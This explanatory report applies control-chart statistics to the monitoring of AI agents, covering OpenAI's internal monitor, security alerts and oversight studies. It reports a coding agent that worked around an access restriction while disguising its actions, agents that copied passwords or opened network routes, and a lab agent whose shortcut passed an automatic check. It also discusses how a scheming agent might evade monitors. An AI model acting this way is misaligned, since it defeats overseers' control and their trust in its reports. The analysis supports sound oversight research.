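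A common ranking score is the negative logarithm of the p-value. Woodall, Kodali and Yashchin (2018), in *Discussion of "Scaling-up process characterization"*, say that monitoring systems use it extensively to measure the severity of a signal. However, it measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the harm the change does. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 trajectories a day, a rise in formatting errors from 1.00% to 1.15% has a p-value of about one in a million, which gives a score of 6. A day with five deletions instead of the usual one has a p-value of about 0.4% and a score of only 2.4, so it would rank below the formatting errors.

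If the company tolerated the rise to 1.15%, IBM's acceptable levels would keep it off the list, but the deletions would still need a separate rule.

Ranking also doesn't help when the data are wrong. The operators of the escalator monitoring system had to revise their data selection after false alarms, and Zwetsloot and colleagues say the company expects more changes as it builds new escalators, old ones wear out, and maintenance policies and safety rules change. Vibration monitoring also has to distinguish normal operation from energy-saving modes, in which a healthy machine behaves differently. Agents have similar modes, such as planned tests, which can produce alarms unrelated to customers' work.

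### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents it uses internally, some of which can reach the code and documentation of the company's own safeguards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session after it ends, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning. The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules. It assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes and sends suspicious cases to people.

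Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them from OpenAI's planned tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that coherently schemes against its users.

If the total was 30 million trajectories, about one in 30,000 raised a moderate alert. That is roughly seven alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate each one properly. Even if every alert was false, the false-alarm rate at this level would be no higher than about one in 30,000. Tarre doesn't report how many of the alerts were real problems, or how many alerts there were at lower levels.

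The alerts were useful in at least one case. An agent tried several ways around an access restriction, and disguised what it was doing, before it switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour. It rewrote them, and similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. In control-chart terms, the engineers found an assignable cause and removed part of it. More generally, OpenAI found that its models were too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task, but it saw no evidence of goals beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

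#### What the absence of serious alerts can show

OpenAI checked for misses mainly by comparing the monitor's alerts with employees' own reports. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported, and some they hadn't. This would be good evidence of high recall if employees and the monitor noticed problems independently of each other, because the employees' reports would then be a fair sample of all the problems.

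Employees and the monitor probably don't detect problems independently, since conspicuous behaviour is easier for both to spot. Suppose there were 200 real incidents, 20 of them obvious. Employees report only the 20 obvious ones. The monitor catches those 20 and half of the other 180. It has caught everything employees reported, but its recall is 110 out of 200, or 55%.

Tarre doesn't give the number of reports, which also matters. Even if the reports were a fair sample, ten with no misses would show only that recall was probably above 74%, while 50 would show that it was probably above 94%.

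The absence of top-level alerts has a similar weakness. Zero alerts in 30 million trajectories means, with 95% confidence, that the monitor raises such alerts less than once in 10 million trajectories. But if the monitor recognises only one in ten of the most serious cases, about 30 of them could have occurred without an alert. A scheming agent would also have a reason to make itself hard to recognise. The monitor is an OpenAI model and may share some of the agents' blind spots, although OpenAI also uses older models as monitors.

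OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses problems in real work. Random checks wouldn't solve this at its scale. If one unflagged trajectory in 100,000 contained a serious error, people would have to read about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. That would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes per trajectory.

Planned tests are a more practical way to measure recall because the testers know how many problems they planted. In one set of tests, an agent tried to sabotage code changes, and OpenAI's latest monitor caught every attempt. OpenAI notes that these tests were in several ways easier for the monitor than real work. Many of the 1,000 moderate alerts also came from planned tests, but readers can't calculate recall from an alert count unless the company also reports how many tests the monitor missed.

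Coverage is another limit. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local setups, but 0.1% of 30 million trajectories would be 30,000, or 30 for every moderate alert. Problems could be more common in these trajectories than elsewhere, because an unusual setup may lack other safeguards as well.

### Monitoring agents that customers run

OpenAI also monitors agents that other companies build on its models and run through its API, the interface their software uses to call them. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes a check of whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when a mistake could be serious, such as when it reads or sends sensitive data or makes destructive changes.

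This choice avoids two difficulties with baselines. The check doesn't need a history of what is normal for each customer's agent, and a harmless change in style or token use shouldn't trigger it. But it needs a model that can work out what the user wanted, which may be hard when instructions are vague.

What happens after a flag depends on how the customer's software connects to OpenAI.

| Type of request | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can it stop the conversation automatically? |
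|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that lets OpenAI recognise a continuing conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes | No, but the customer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

These differences can mislead a customer who charts the number of alerts. If the customer moves half of its traffic from Chat Completions to the Responses API, alerts may rise even though its agents behave as before. The customer would need to plot alerts as a share of monitored requests.

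The monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, so a deletion may be complete before anyone raises an alarm, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. It also says that someone should review the agent's actions after a flag, but that a flag doesn't prove the agent disobeyed or the user broke a rule. An alert may give only a category, or no reason at all, so the customer has to keep its own records of what the agent did.

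The guide warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but gives no rates for either. A customer could estimate both rates by planting known errors in a test project and running ordinary tasks as well.

### Coding agents in company security systems

Most companies already have security software that monitors for signs of an intruder, such as a program that reads stored passwords or opens an external connection. This software wasn't designed for AI agents, and coding agents now do many of the same things as part of their work.

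*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviewed about 16.9 million security alerts from companies that use the security firm Intezer. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, were related to AI. Intezer sorted the alerts itself, and it sells software that investigates alerts automatically, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies receive too many for people to handle.

| Intezer's category | Share of AI-related alerts | Approximate number | Example |
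|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | An AI company's genuine installer sets off a ransomware rule |
| Risk | 5.8% | 4,200 | A coding agent runs with its permission prompts switched off |
| Attack | 0.02% | 15 | A fraudulent email impersonates an AI company |

None of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent. The ones that Fishbein describes were mostly emails that used the names of well-known AI firms as bait. "AI-related" therefore covers both emails like these and the behaviour of agents.

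If risks and attacks both count as real problems, the precision of these alerts was about 6%, much better than the 0.9% in the earlier example of a monitor for rare errors. One rule at one customer produced 55% of the AI-related alerts that Intezer's software rated critical, so correcting that rule would have removed more than half of them. The rule had flagged a developer's agent that was setting up its working environment as an intruder moving tools between computers.

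AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, an average of about 67% a month. Fishbein also writes that they grew 18-fold in six months, which doesn't match unless the periods differ. More people were using agents and Intezer was adding customers during the same period, so the growth isn't evidence that agents became more dangerous or that the rules became less accurate. Separating these causes would require dividing the alerts by the number of agents or trajectories, as a p-chart does.

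#### Alerts that nobody saw

Software closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, about 59,600, without showing them to a person. Another 5.4%, about 3,900, went to a human analyst, and the rest were flagged for follow-up. The number of alerts that analysts saw is close to the number of risks and attacks, but Fishbein doesn't say how much the two groups overlap.

Intezer's automatic verdicts were imperfect. Its software judged 79.8% of the alerts benign, while its later investigation classed 94.1% as noise. At least 14% of the alerts, or some 10,000, were therefore noise that the software had first rated as suspicious or malicious. Threats wrongly judged benign would be more serious, and would most likely be among the alerts that the software closed, but Fishbein doesn't report a search for them. A review of alerts also couldn't find behaviour that triggered no rule. Fishbein's example is employees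 who share company data with an outside AI service, which security software on their computers hardly ever detects.

Some of the risks would be easy to overlook in this much noise. One agent copied a computer's entire password store to a temporary file to get a single password. Another opened a route from the public internet to a developer's machine. Nobody had attacked either company, and the agents were doing what their users wanted, but an attacker could have exploited either the copied passwords or the open route.

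Fishbein advises companies to adjust the rules that raise the most false alarms. But a team that sets its software to ignore everything a coding agent does would also miss the copied passwords. A narrow exception is safer, such as exempting one signed installer from the ransomware rule.

An agent usually acts under its user's name, so the logs mix its actions with the person's. Before agents were common, an action that the user knew nothing about was strong evidence of an intruder. Now the agent may have taken it, so a rule that flags such actions is much less precise. Fishbein suggests running agents in isolated environments, which limits the damage they can do and separates their activity from people's, so a company can give each group its own baseline.

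### Security teams' opinions of their baselines

Many companies don't yet have such a baseline. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour-based security software. Nearly half of the security professionals surveyed said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. Few answered in between, which could mean that companies differ greatly or that respondents understood the question differently.

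About 76% of respondents said their organisations kept baselines for user sign-ins, and roughly half said they kept them for AI agents. Yet about 72% thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people. Non-human accounts include scheduled backups and other predictable software, so both answers could be true, but they suggest caution about self-ratings. A team that has never looked for deviations its monitor missed could sincerely rate the monitor as extremely effective, and the survey has no counts of alarms or misses to compare with the ratings.

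Respondents' examples show why a baseline is hard to define. In one healthcare organisation, an authorised user might log in several times in three months and then stay away for a year. A monitor that flags long absences would raise a false alarm whenever that person came back. The security chief of a software company described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team might see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

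An agent that exists for 30 seconds never builds up a history of its own, so a monitor can compare it only with other agents that had the same kind of task. Pogorelec notes that a security team may need to know what the task was and whose permissions the agent used. If the logs don't record these details, the team can't form the right comparison group, however much traffic it stores.

### How developers check agents in use

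The people who build agents often rely on simpler methods. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use. They collected the data between April and November 2025, so practice has probably changed since. Many participants came through the researchers' professional networks, and the answers are self-reported.

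Of the 31 developers who answered the evaluation question, 74% used human review, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, the true share using human review in a similar group could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Among the interviewed teams, 15 of 20 had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers). They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of live work. Regulated fields lack public data for benchmarks, and two teams needed months to collect and label their own.

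Some teams also have to wait a long time to learn whether an agent was right. Pan and colleagues give the example of AI agents used in insurance, whose mistakes are discovered only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Coding agents are unusual in that compilers and tests can check part of their work immediately.

Developers often compensate by limiting what an agent can do. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some could only read data and suggest actions, which an engineer then carried out. These limits reduce the harm a missed error can cause, but they also leave little for a monitor like CURA to add up. For such agents, the person who approves actions is the main monitor, and the company needs to know how often that person approves a bad action.

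#### Sampling the confident answers

All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. The judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts read the low-scoring answers. Teams also sent experts a random sample of high-scoring answers so they could find errors that the judge had approved.

Statisticians have studied a similar arrangement for factories where some variables are expensive to measure. Epprecht, Aparisi and Ruiz (2017) review charts that normally use only the cheap variables. If the latest point crosses a warning line, the next sample includes the expensive ones too. Some of these designs detect shifts even faster than measuring every variable each time, and at a lower cost. But when researchers optimised an EWMA-based version purely for speed, in nearly every case it measured all the variables in more than 95% of samples.

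A judge's score for an agent's behaviour is easier to obtain than an expert's opinion. Experts still need to review a random sample of high-scoring cases, because a fault the judge can't detect won't lower the score.

A small sample can be useful. Suppose a judge approves 1,000 answers a day and 1% of them contain an error. Experts who read a random 5% would see 50 answers a day and find about 15 errors a month, enough for a rough estimate of how many errors the judge approves. But errors that occur in one answer in 10,000 would turn up only about once every 200 days. Pan and colleagues don't report what share of answers the teams sampled or how many errors they found.

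### Errors that scientists found in an agent's work

All of these methods assume that an expert who looks at an agent's work will recognise a mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, examined this assumption in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's scientists were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks acceptably.

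In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer was within tolerance and passed the automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps, and they called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

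A monitor that compared only final answers would have counted this trajectory as a success. Repeating the task on varied data could expose such errors without anyone reading every step, because a bad method is less likely to succeed by luck each time. Suppose one fly in five is typical enough for the answer to pass. The shortcut would then pass on all of five different recordings only about three times in 10,000.

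Another task was to decide whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air in each frame of a video. The lead researcher checked the analysis with a simple plot. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so the two lines on the plot should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has already gone wrong, and a person who knows flies can see it at a glance.

The plot couldn't reveal every error. Some programming languages number the first frame 0 and others 1, and an agent that overlooks the difference when it moves data between them will attach every label to the wrong frame. The code still runs, and the plot still looks plausible. A program would be better than a person at finding this error, because it could shift all the labels by one frame in either direction and test whether they matched the recorded leg speeds more closely.

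These cases don't show how often people notice failures while an agent is working. The scientists examined the results and logs after the agents had run, and Passi and Singh didn't count missed errors. The cases do suggest that people notice a failure more easily when someone has chosen a display that makes it visible. Passi and Singh recommend showing users a few such cues instead of everything the agent does.

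In a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, researchers asked which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer. Reading them would take about half an hour, and a user trying to follow along would also have to keep up with changing plans.

Better agents could be harder for people to monitor. Passi and Singh argue that when an agent is nearly always right, its users become complacent and are less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

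### What a chart of OpenAI's alerts could show

None of these companies or researchers published a control chart of a deployed agent, but OpenAI's figures are detailed enough to estimate the limits for one. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or roughly 46 a week. If the alerts were independent, the control limits for the weekly count would be about 26 and 66.

This chart would mix real problems with planned tests, so a busy week for the testers could push the count over the upper limit. If half of the alerts came from tests, a separate chart for the other half would average 23 alerts a week, with limits of about 9 and 37. The company would also need to divide the weekly count by the number of trajectories if its use of agents was growing.

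The chart could then help show whether OpenAI's new instructions to its agents worked. If they cut real alerts from 23 to 12 a week, the count would fall below the lower limit in about 15% of weeks, so the chart would take six or seven weeks on average to signal the improvement. A CUSUM chart would be quicker. Either chart would show only that the monitor was raising fewer alarms, which would also happen if the agents had become better at hiding the same behaviour. To tell which had happened, OpenAI would have to run a similar set of planned tests before and after the change and compare the share the monitor caught.
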